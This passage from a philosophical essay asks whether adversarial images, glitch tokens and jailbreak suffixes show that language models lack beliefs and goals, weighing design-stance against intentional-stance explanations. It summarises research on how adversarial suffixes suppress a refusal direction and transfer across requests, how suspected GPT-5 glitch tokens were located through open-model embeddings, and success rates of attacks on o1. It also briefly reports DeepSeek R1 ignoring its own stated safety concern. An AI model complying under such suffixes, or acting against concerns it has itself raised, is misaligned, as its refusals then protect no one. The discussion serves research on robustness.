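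Even so, once we know about the second pattern, we should use it where it applies. Dennett says that predictions from the design stance override those from the intentional stance, although they take more effort. Someone who has found a glitch token in the weights has no reason to expect the model to repeat it just because the model is usually helpful.

### When one failure is too many

Dennett also has Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones doesn't. Dennett argues that even if Brown is right, his interpretation isn't necessarily the better one, because Jones can attribute his own error to noise, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts whether Ella will order steak or lobster.

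Nobody responsible for Ella's safety could treat those two errors alike. The compression test does, because each exception takes about the same number of bits to record. The test also depends on how often a description fails on average, which may be very different from how badly it can fail. If P(x) is the probability of receiving input x, and e(x) is the probability that the description is wrong about the response to x, then

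average error = Σₓ P(x) · e(x), and worst-case error = maxₓ e(x).

If a string always makes a chatbot break its rule, the worst-case error is 1. But if people type that string only once in a billion requests, it adds almost nothing to the average error.

Testing a chatbot on randomly chosen requests estimates its average failure rate. Suppose it passes all of 10,000 such tests. If its failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. We can then be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 0.03% of such requests. A service that handles a million requests a day could still have 300 failures in that time, and the tests put no limit on the failure rate for inputs that somebody has deliberately searched for.

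This is a strong reason not to rely on a chatbot's apparent goals as a guarantee of safety, but we can accept it and still describe the chatbot by its goals. A bank manager may think the cashiers are honest, and predict their behaviour correctly on almost every working day, but still count the money and require two people to open the vault. Describing people by their beliefs and goals gives no worst-case guarantee either, as the drugged watchman shows. Dennett's considerations include the danger of errors, so he can agree that Jones's pattern is a bad choice for some purposes and a good one for others.

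A guarantee would have to come from the design stance, and knowing part of the mechanism isn't enough. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the connections that suffixes rely on, some attacks still succeeded.

### Does compression measure the right thing?

McAllister also thinks Dennett's test counts too few patterns as real. We can split any data set into a pattern and a remainder in endlessly many ways, and he argues that something in the world must have caused whichever pattern we pick. For example, astronomers who studied starlight used to disregard the lines that atmospheric ozone leaves in its spectrum, but those lines are evidence of the ozone. In his view, every pattern is real, and any limit on how much noise a real pattern may have is only a convention.

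If so, calling beliefs a real pattern gives them no special status, and we would still need to know how well the pattern predicts new cases. McAllister replies that if a pattern fits new data worse than old, we learn only that it has more noise than we thought. That may be right about whether the pattern is real, but a bettor would no longer have a reason to use a rule whose exception rate rose from 1% to 50%. For explaining chatbots, the rate of exceptions and the range of inputs the pattern covers matter more than whether we call it real.

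The philosopher John Haugeland had a different worry, about what kind of thing an exception is. One participant in *Reading for Feburary* (Streetlight, 2016), an online discussion of Haugeland's essay *Pattern and Being*, explains that for him an object is a pattern governed by standards that it could fail to meet. In chess, for example, if a piece that we took for a rook moves diagonally, we look for an explanation instead of just noting an exception. Perhaps somebody cheated, we misread the board or the game isn't chess. For beliefs, the standard is rationality, so a single absurd answer may call for an explanation even if it takes only a few bits to record.

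Haugeland also held that such standards are fundamentally social, since people hold one another to them. A chess computer can't cheat, tip over the table or lose on purpose to cheer up a friend. Dennett (1993) replied in *Back from the Drawing Board* that social standards could have developed only in creatures that already tended to avoid error. He also thought the intentional stance would work just as well for a robot that gathers firewood and has no social life. But he granted that he had "scarcely begun to answer" this and related challenges, and he didn't defend compression as a test in his reply.

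If Haugeland is right, we also need to know whether a system treats its exceptions as mistakes. The mathematician who says "forty-five" by mistake will correct herself, but an image classifier can't correct its answer of "gibbon". A chatbot may withdraw a wrong sum when a user points out the error, but it might do so only because assistants in its training text apologize at that point. We can't find out whether that is the reason by counting its errors.

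## Which explanations predicted something new

Almost any explanation will fit a failure that has already happened. After ChatGPT answered "distribute", one person could say it was avoiding a forbidden word and another that its training text had left out a username, and both would fit the transcript. Philosophers call fitting an explanation to known facts "accommodation", and distinguish it from predicting new ones.

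An explanation can succeed at three levels. The lowest is fitting known cases. The next is predicting cases that nobody used to build the explanation, such as how the model will respond to tokens it hasn't yet been asked to repeat. An explanation can do this without identifying the cause, just as a falling barometer predicts storms but doesn't cause them. The most demanding test is to predict what will happen when somebody changes the supposed cause, for example by giving the model the same text split into different tokens.

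### Why new facts count for more

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. We should trust her prediction for the last toss far more, because someone who was guessing would get 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if we had thought that only one person in a billion could foresee coin tosses, we should now be almost certain that she can.

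The philosopher Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole research programmes. Scientists keep their central claims and adjust the assumptions around them when a result doesn't fit. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the adjusted theories also predict unexpected facts, and pseudoscientific to the extent that they don't. If someone defends the forbidden-word reading by adding that the model was annoyed on one occasion and sly on another, that adjustment predicts nothing.

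A fact can count in a theory's favour even if people already knew it. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it with general relativity, but he didn't use it to build the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall says we should ask whether the theorist needed the fact to fill a gap in the theory, and denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

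The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists calculate it from the bright and dark bands the light produces after passing through two slits. The bands then fit the theory, but they support the theory with that wavelength filled in only if we have other reasons to think light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports the wave theory itself. An interpreter who attributes a new belief to the model to match each odd answer has only done the equivalent of calculating the wavelength.

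Some philosophers think prediction is overrated. John Stuart Mill said that successful predictions impress the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes argued that a lucky guess is no better supported for having been made before the evidence came in. Deborah Mayo points out that if we calculate a class's average test score from the students' scores, those scores support our answer as strongly as any evidence could, even though we used them to get it. Similarly, finding that " practition" appeared only 13 times in a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text is good evidence that it was rare, although nobody predicted the number. Fitting an explanation to known facts becomes suspicious when people could have adjusted the explanation to fit whatever happened, whether or not it was true. Chemists once held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. When they learned that some things gain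 weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

### Finding GPT-5's glitch tokens without its weights

OpenAI keeps GPT-5's weights private, but its open gpt-oss models use the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. In September 2025, a researcher used the embeddings of gpt-oss to pick out suspected glitch tokens and tried them on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India.

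A larger test used the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings, mostly phrases from gambling and adult websites. The researcher asked several models to translate each phrase and name its language, repeating each question four times. In the published results for 49 phrases, GPT-5 was always right for 18, sometimes right for 12, and never right for 19. Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the phrases weren't hard in themselves.

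GPT-5's failures also helped predict those of the larger gpt-oss model, which failed every time on 15 of the 19 phrases GPT-5 failed on, but on only 5 of the 18 that GPT-5 always got right. OpenAI presumably trained the two models on similar text.

The test gave less support to the theory behind it. If a token never appears in training, weight decay should shrink its embedding. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, but nearly all were reserved entries or isolated bytes. The spam phrases had unusually long embeddings, and the researcher couldn't say why. Embedding length therefore helped to find failures, but in the opposite direction from what weight decay would suggest.

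The link with training text had better support. Phrases with more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tended to get more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.448 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). Some GitHub pages list spam phrases to block, so a few of these phrases may have reached the training text that way. The answer "people" also suggests that GPT-5 had learned roughly what the Abkhaz word means but not how to write it.

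The training-data explanation also predicts that a model will do better if it receives ordinary tokens in place of a glitch token. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the tokenizer's rules for building the glitch tokens. In two models this repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, but it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens, so the total number of failures rose. For example, deleting the rule that builds "rastructure" stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

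GlitchPatch avoided this damage by replacing only the glitch tokens. Its preliminary ranking of possible replacements agreed fairly well with how much each one helped, with an average rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.72 in three models.

### Which suffixes carry over to other requests

A suffix found for one dangerous request sometimes works on others. If it worked as an argument about its original subject, we would expect it to work best on requests with similar meanings. If it works by weakening the refusal direction, measurements of the model's internal activity should be better than similarity of meaning at predicting which other requests it works on.

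*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* compared these possibilities in four open models, using 990,000 pairs of a suffix and a request per model. The researchers measured similarity of meaning in two ways and took three internal measurements: how strongly the request activated the refusal direction, how much the suffix reduced that activation, and how much the suffix changed activity in other directions. The table gives the share of the variation in success each approach accounted for.

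| Model | Similarity of meaning | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.6% to 4.8% | 68.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | about 0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4% to 3.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3% to 0.8% | 19.4% |

The internal measurements clearly did better than similarity of meaning, but the comparison favours them. The researchers took some of them after the model had read the request and suffix together, whereas similarity of meaning depends only on the two requests. Those later measurements can predict the result well without explaining what produced the model's internal state.

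The researchers also fitted their equations to the same pairings that they report on, so the percentages in the table don't show how well the equations would predict held-out pairings. The internal measurements accounted for 35.4% of the variation when suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. In the other direction they accounted for 4.0%, and no measurement had a statistically significant effect, probably because so few of those suffixes worked.

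The weak effect of meaning is evidence against the idea that suffixes work by giving the model a persuasive message about a particular subject. They could still carry a general message, such as "please comply", that works equally well on any subject.

### Vulnerability from shared dimensions

The theory of superposition has produced some of the most detailed forecasts about adversarial images. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for at most 20 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If a network stores 100 features there, some of their directions must overlap. Suppose feature i is active with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, of length 1. When the network reads feature j, it gets

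aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the other features. In ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the sum is usually small. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their contributions add up.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calculates how superposition can make very small networks more vulnerable to small input changes. The effects of each input feature on the reading of feature j form a vector, and an input change of length η can move that reading by up to η times the vector's length. Without superposition, the vector is (1, 0, 0, …), which has length 1. If 99 other features each have an effect of size 0.2, its length is √(1 + 99 × 0.2²), or about 2.2, so the same change can move the reading more than twice as far. When the researchers trained such networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed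 the number of features per dimension.

They listed other consequences. Robust networks should perform worse, because they have to give up superposition and store fewer features, and they might be easier to interpret. Adversarial images should transfer between networks if the training data largely determine how features are arranged. Researchers already knew about these phenomena, but by Worrall's standard the phenomena can still support the theory if they follow from it without special adjustments. The drop in performance does follow fairly directly, but transfer depended on the extra assumption about training data, which needed its own test.

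*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that correctly predicted how changing the training data would affect the transfer of attacks between networks. The researchers trained small networks on artificial data and controlled which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers linked inputs in pairs, 33% transferred. When they linked all the inputs in a ring, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. The researchers also gave some networks as many dimensions as classes. Those networks stored the classes without overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

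They also derived the most effective change mathematically, and found that attacks discovered by an automatic search pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random changes scored about 0). The search would probably have found this direction whatever had made the network vulnerable, because it worked by following gradients, and in a network this simple their formula is just the gradient of the difference between two scores. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also point out that the formula alone isn't enough to show that superposition is the cause.

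The theory's predictions held fairly well for real photographs. It implied that an attack meant to turn "truck" into "car" would also change the scores of other classes, depending on how their directions overlap. In one example, the attack lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The theory also implied that this relationship would be stronger in networks that represent the classes in fewer dimensions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 in networks with two dimensions before the final scores and 0.16 in those with ten.

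The two-dimensional networks were also much less accurate on normal photographs (58.7% compared with 89.3%), so they aren't typical classifiers. But the same trend appeared in networks that weren't forced into so few dimensions. When stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions they effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. However, Shi and colleagues note that resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the number of dimensions fell. If networks with little overlap between classes are still easy to fool, overlap in the last layer can't be the whole explanation. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary.

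*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* claims another successful prediction, that robust networks should have less superposition. Because nobody can directly count the features in a real network, the researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct an image classifier's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust versions of the classifier, which the researchers took as a sign of less superposition.

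Supporters of the superposition theory argue that it should get credit for this surprising result even if somebody later finds another explanation. Karl Popper similarly valued theories that make risky predictions. The result deserves some credit, but the measurement is indirect. Shi and colleagues describe a study that estimated the number of features in a different way and found that the number can rise as networks become more robust. Even in small artificial networks, the theory's supporters were surprised to find that vulnerability fell for a while as features began to pair up in opposite directions. The supporters' paper also uses superposition to explain six facts about adversarial examples, such as why the changes look like noise, but most of these explanations fit the theory to facts that were already known.

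### Forecasts from beliefs and goals

We should judge belief-and-goal accounts by the same standard. They predict most of a chatbot's ordinary answers, including those to questions nobody has asked before, and can sometimes predict an unusual mistake.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that Google's Gemma 3 27B made when explaining a piece of code. A function called "randomNum" took two numbers, named "max" and "min", picked a random whole number from zero to one less than "max", and added "min". For 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but the model usually said between 2 and 9. A hurried programmer might make the same mistake by trusting the names. If the model believed what the names suggested, it should do better when they are changed to "a" and "b". Renaming them reduced the error from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

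The researchers' own explanation was that the model relied too heavily on the names, with no mention of beliefs. They also used an AI system that tried several changes before settling on an explanation, so this wasn't purely a prediction made in advance. But the example shows that people can use a false-belief explanation to identify something to change and predict the effect.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether looking inside a model improves such forecasts. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect a particular behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that describe the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, and this held for predictors from three companies. The tools' output often described both the changed part of the prompt and the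 behaviour, but hardly ever linked them as cause and effect.

The predictors that read only the conversation didn't have to reason about beliefs, so this result isn't direct evidence for the intentional stance. The researchers also left out cases where a small change in wording, such as renaming a character from Sarah to Anna, altered an answer for no apparent reason. These cases resemble glitch tokens more than the coding mistake does, but including them didn't change the main result.

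### The explanations compared

Some of these explanations concern a single kind of failure, while others cover much more of what a model does.

| Explanation | What it forecast in advance | Result | What it explained only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant with beliefs and goals | Ordinary answers, and that a model would complete a coin toss in favour of a task it prefers | Mostly right, and 88% against 1% in one coin test | Odd answers, by adding moods or motives |
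| A forbidden word | That the model would avoid or refuse to say it | Fits some evasions but not "distribute", and identified no tokens in advance | Evasions and insults |
| Persuasion by a suffix | That the model would want to help with the request | Wrong for two Qwen models, which wrote about other subjects | Compliance |
| A message in garbled text | That models could answer new questions about it | 80% right for invented facts and 54% for arithmetic | Why some garbled prompts work on several models |
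| What a picture looks like to people | Which label a network would choose | 74% right with a random alternative, but close to chance when the other labels also suited the picture | Labels such as "baseball" for red stitching |
| Under-trained tokens | Which tokens would fail, and that ordinary tokens would help | Mostly right, but many simple replacements failed | Why usernames and fragments entered the vocabulary |
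| Small changes that add up | That a deep network would share more mistakes with a linear classifier than with a less linear one | Right, with the same wrong label 84.6% of the time against 54.3% | Why adversarial images exist |
| Non-robust features | That a network could learn normal labels from faint changes | 43.7% right in the stricter test, against 10% by guessing | Why adversarial images exist |
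| Superposition | That transfer would depend on which inputs occur together, and which other scores an attack would change | Transfer rose from 5% to 98%, but the forecasts of other scores were weak in networks with little overlap | Why the changes look like noise |
| Attention and the refusal direction | That weakening a few connections would stop suffixes from working | Success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% | Which suffixes carry over to other requests |
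| An unfinished document | Nothing before people noticed Claude Opus 5's strange replies | No test in advance | Why the replies continued the user's text |

The design-stance explanations predicted more about these failures than explanations based on beliefs and goals did, and several held up when researchers tested them by intervention. The comparison somewhat favors the design stance, however, because researchers with access to a model's weights or training data can look for exactly the cases where such an explanation should succeed, while few people run comparable tests of the beliefs and goals they attribute to a chatbot.

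None of these explanations could have predicted that ChatGPT would write "distribute". To predict a model's response to a new glitch token, a researcher would have to work out from the model's weights which word it will write, and publish the answer before anyone types the token.

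## Whether these failures show that a model has no beliefs or goals

Suppose a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor will start to doubt that she understands arithmetic. She may have cheated, or memorized the answers to questions he had used before. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use this example to introduce a common argument against attributing minds to language models. Applied to adversarial images, glitch tokens and suffixes, the argument goes like this:

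1. If a system has beliefs and goals, its behaviour stays sensible when something irrelevant to them changes.
2. Meaningless changes, such as a faint pattern or a string of gibberish, overturn what AI models do.
3. So the models have no beliefs or goals.
4. What looks like understanding is a surface pattern picked up from the training data.

Grzankowski and colleagues quote a user who drew a similar conclusion after a chatbot got a riddle wrong: "AI is still at the point of pure regurgitation".

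If the first premise allowed no exceptions, people would have no beliefs either, since they see illusions and make slips of the tongue. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore consider a weaker version, in which a failure only lowers our confidence that the system has the ability in question. How much it should do so depends on how likely the failure would be with and without the ability:

odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure | ability) / P(failure | no ability).

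Suppose a student who understands arithmetic has a 5% chance of failing the other tests, and one who doesn't has a 60% chance. If a student fails them, the odds that she understands arithmetic fall by a factor of twelve. Failure on a glitch token is weaker evidence, because a model will probably fail on a token that rarely appeared in its training data whether or not it has beliefs. If the chance of failure is 90% for a model with beliefs and 95% for one without, a failure lowers the odds that the model has beliefs by only about 5%.

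Adversarial suffixes are harder to dismiss in this way. If a model had a firm goal of not helping with dangerous requests, we wouldn't expect twenty meaningless tokens to make it comply.

### Beliefs and goals can fail separately

ChatGPT's answer of "distribute" is a reason to doubt that it knew which word the user had typed. The answer is a much weaker reason to doubt that ChatGPT wanted to help, since a helpful person who misheard a word would also repeat the wrong one. It is not evidence about whether ChatGPT believed that Paris is in France.

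When a suffix undoes a refusal, it casts doubt on the model's goal rather than its beliefs. *HARC* found that harmfulness and refusal are separable inside models, so the model may still register that the request is harmful. An image classifier that labels a panda "gibbon" has no apparent goals, so its error bears only on whether it recognizes pandas.

A sceptic therefore needs widespread failures of more than one kind to show that models have neither beliefs nor goals. The replies to the argument mostly concern beliefs and are less convincing when applied to goals.

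### Other explanations for a failure

Grzankowski and colleagues reject the first premise as too simple, and they also doubt that a failure shows a missing ability. One of their reasons is that something may keep a system from showing what it knows. For example, models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", but they received the word as a few tokens, not as letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with eyesight.

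They also point out that some of the models' mistakes resemble human ones. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Language models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to operate on the boy says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer when the user changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash. Both people and models apparently recognized a familiar question and answered it too quickly.

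This comparison fits the altered riddle better than it fits adversarial suffixes. The riddle misled the models because it resembled one they knew, but a suffix can work without resembling anything familiar, and a string of gibberish at the end of the question isn't what makes people answer "two".

The sceptic must also decide which features a belief must have. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system that never feels it has no beliefs, however consistent its answers are. A looser definition, which counts any system that chooses sensibly between actions as having beliefs, would include even a chess computer. The first premise also requires deciding how sensible the behaviour must remain and which changes are irrelevant. For example, the pattern that makes a network label a photograph of a panda "gibbon"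 looks irrelevant to us, but among the photographs the network learned from, it may be good evidence of a gibbon.

Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss the claim that models only reproduce patterns, since all they do is predict the next token. This rules out beliefs only if explaining an output by next-token prediction conflicts with explaining it by beliefs, and the two explanations may be compatible. A neuroscientist can explain how a patient's arm moved without showing that the patient had no reason to move it. The next-token explanation must also be better than the one based on beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues object that "it predicts the next token" fits any output after the fact but can't be used to forecast what a model will output.

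They are right about the slogan, but more specific explanations, such as under-training, can be used to make predictions. Still, a list of under-trained tokens doesn't help predict what a model will say about French history, so it isn't an alternative to predicting those answers from the model's beliefs.

Grzankowski and colleagues call their position modest inflationism. They argue that we should accept the common view that chatbots have beliefs and desires by default, until evidence defeats it, as it did for ELIZA. They apply this only to mental states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as belief in the representationalist sense, and not to consciousness, which requires much more. They would change their minds if errors formed a "sufficiently catastrophic" pattern, but they don't say how bad that would have to be.

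Henry Shevlin notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) that companies deliberately design chatbots to seem human. People's readiness to attribute beliefs to these chatbots may therefore reflect this design as much as any beliefs the chatbots have, which would make it weaker evidence for such beliefs than it seems.

### How much inconsistency is too much?

Lederman and Mahowald replace the first premise with the looser interpretationist standard, under which a model can have beliefs even if some of its behaviour makes no sense, as long as beliefs explain enough of the rest.

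In one of their examples, somebody tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model then says that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We could have predicted these answers by supposing that the model believes what it was told and knows what professors do. If it makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it is still useful, because we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu contradicted one another wildly, at some point it would no longer help to say that it believed anything about Lu. If it did this with every question on every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs at all.

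The answer therefore depends on how common the inconsistency is and how far it spreads. Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different answers, some of them probabilities and others decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

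The researchers then tried to summarize what the model believed about each case in a single number z between 0 and 1. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · log(z / (1 − z)),

where p is the probability that the model says yes, and α and β are the same for every case but differ between questions. If z is 0.6 and α is 0, the model says yes 60% of the time when β is 1, and 88% of the time when β is 5. A high β means that the model decides almost entirely by whether its belief is above or below a threshold.

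With a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any behaviour, just as an interpreter can find a belief to fit any act. Smolin and Wilder prevented this by requiring the probability of a decision to rise or fall steadily with z.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Using two numbers instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions. The method also worked fairly well on ways of posing the decision that hadn't been used to fit the formula. The researchers could tell a model to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that would win two units or lose one. All three should lead to the same decisions, and for the best models they largely did.

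Less capable models were much harder to predict, and their answers were less consistent with one another. For example, such a model might say an event is 60% likely but turn down a bet on it at 2:1, even though the bet would gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 units on average per unit staked.

These results count against a broad version of the second premise, in which almost any irrelevant change overturns what a model does. They don't test the narrow version, because the prompts were all in sensible English. Researchers could add gibberish to the same prompts and see whether z still predicts the answers. If z failed only with strings that somebody had searched for, an interpretationist could treat the failures as exceptions to an otherwise reliable pattern. If ordinary typing errors also made z fail, the case for beliefs would be much weaker.

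### Having the information and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein test separately for internal representations and for stable dispositions to act, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second.

They think the evidence for representations is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe's error rate was 1.7%. Other researchers have suggested that this model chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. If so, it represents the board but does less reasoning about it than we might suppose.

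The evidence about action is less clear. Software agents built on language models can break a programming job into steps, test their work and change the plan when something fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and desires. But the user supplies their goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that an agent without lasting memory starts each session from scratch. They call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to attributing beliefs and desires to these models, because a small change in wording can change what a model does.

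They offer two possible replies, without fully endorsing either. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so a model's outputs can vary without any one agent having unstable goals. If a model writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday, Monday's agent might want to write a poem and Tuesday's might want to win. The other is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, and that a model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

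Neither reply explains adversarial suffixes well. If adding a suffix creates a different agent, we would have to posit a new agent for almost every string. A goal of pleasing the user might explain why a model complies with the suffix, but it doesn't explain why the model refused without it, when the user also wanted an answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein's division helps describe a successful attack. By their standards, the information about harm that survives inside the model is good evidence of a representation but poor evidence of a belief that guides action. They want more tests of whether a model keeps the same strategy in a game when the prompt changes. They also expect studies of how models use their representations to eventually settle the question for representationalists, because researchers have "perfect internal access" to the models.

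Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that access to a model's internals will be enough to establish what it believes. A lawyer can take her client's innocence for granted in court without believing it. Philosophers call this acceptance. What someone accepts depends on what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another. A probe that detects whether a model treats a sentence as true can't easily distinguish belief from acceptance. To do that, researchers would have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the model does.

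Gibberish in a prompt normally changes neither the evidence nor the stakes, so if it reverses what a model treats as true, the model's state isn't behaving like a belief or an acceptance. If the gibberish changes only what the model does, the state may still be a belief that has temporarily stopped affecting its behavior.

Friedman and Duede also raise the possibility that beliefs may be fragmented. Someone might remember a door code at the keypad but be unable to recall it at dinner. On this account, a belief that guides behaviour only in some contexts is still a belief, so a failure in one context doesn't show that the belief is absent. A defender of the account would still have to say in advance in which contexts the belief guides behaviour.

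### Beliefs as a matter of degree

The sceptic assumes that a system either has beliefs or doesn't. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin explores the idea that language models are minimal cognitive agents, with states that resemble beliefs and desires to a limited degree. He suggests measuring belief along several continuous dimensions, so that we can compare people, language models and simpler systems without putting them in the same category. On this view, these failures could show that a model's beliefs are less robust than a person's without showing that it has none.

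Treating belief as a matter of degree could make it too easy to explain failures away, since any failure is compatible with some lower degree of belief. The approach needs a measure that could produce evidence against it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes one. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris, although the two look equally strong when we consider each alone.

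They define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which P(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x),

where x ranges over everything else that the model doesn't disbelieve, P(P | x) is the probability it gives to P when it takes x as given, and t is a threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements and the belief stays above the threshold for 176 of them, its stability is 0.88.

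The researchers estimated these probabilities by applying probes to the internal activity of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. The table gives the median results across models. The last column shows how much of the variation in stability the researchers could predict from the strength of each belief alone.

| Subject | Average stability | Variation predicted from strength |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.88 | 46% |
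| Uses of medicines | 0.71 | 39% |
| Definitions of words | 0.74 | 47% |

The strength of a model's belief therefore explained less than half the variation. Dies and colleagues tested whether stability mattered for behaviour by repeatedly challenging the models' answers in conversation. Among beliefs of equal strength, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

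This modestly supports the graded view, because a measurement of internal activity helped predict which answers would change under pressure. It is less direct evidence that the states are beliefs. Dies and colleagues assumed that a statement counts as a belief when their probe classifies it as true, and they acknowledge that some of the agreement between models may come from the statements or from the shared method. They also conditioned on meaningful statements, so a belief with a stability of 0.88 might still change in response to gibberish. If stability had predicted nothing about behaviour, or had been close to zero for most statements, there would be little reason to describe the models as having even limited beliefs.

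### Goals that nothing defends

Goals need separate standards from beliefs. Friedman and Duede discuss a list of conditions that other philosophers have used to argue that language models have desires. Someone who desires something tends to do what she believes will bring it about, enjoy the prospect of it, think it good, and notice information relevant to it. On this view, a system needs to meet enough of these conditions, but not all of them. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in ordinary conversations meets part of the first condition, but no longer does when somebody adds an adversarial suffix that works.

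Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that such behaviour is shallow. In his view, rewarding good responses to particular kinds of prompt gives a model separate tendencies to help and to refuse, but no way to reason about which should prevail when they conflict. The model follows whichever tendency the wording of the prompt activates more strongly. The training also leaves most of the model's knowledge in place and mainly changes how its replies begin.

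He contrasts this with what people can do. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and then comes across a serious accident has a reason to keep the promise and a reason to stop and help. She can weigh the two and conclude that she should stop. People don't always manage this. An employee may be talked into breaking a security rule by a caller who claims to be a colleague with an urgent deadline, especially if she is tired or in a hurry. But she can ask herself what would happen if she refused and whether there is a safer way to help, and training can make her better at noticing such conflicts.

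Millière therefore comes closest to accepting the sceptic's premises, but only for a model's tendencies to help and refuse. He doesn't conclude that models have no goals. He describes the problem in terms of behaviour to avoid taking a position on what it would mean for an AI system to have values. He also doesn't deny that models have knowledge, since part of his concern is that they know a good deal that could be dangerous.

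His main evidence is readable prompts that set one norm against another. He sets meaningless strings such as suffixes aside because a separate program can easily detect them. Detection makes suffixes less of a practical problem, but it doesn't give the model a firmer goal. His diagnosis still partly fits them. If a model refuses only because a prompt activates a learned tendency, anything that weakens the activation can undo the refusal, even without giving the model a reason to comply, whereas a person would normally need some reason, even a bad one.

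Millière argues that to really deliberate, a model would have to notice conflicts between norms even in unfamiliar situations, judge how much each norm matters there, settle the conflict on principle, and then act on its conclusion. The reasoning models of early 2025 didn't meet this standard. DeepSeek R1 sometimes raised a safety concern in its written reasoning and then ignored it in its answer. OpenAI had trained its o1 model to reason about safety rules before replying, which Millière considers a promising approach, but 28% of attacks still succeeded against o1 in a test that used the most effective known techniques.

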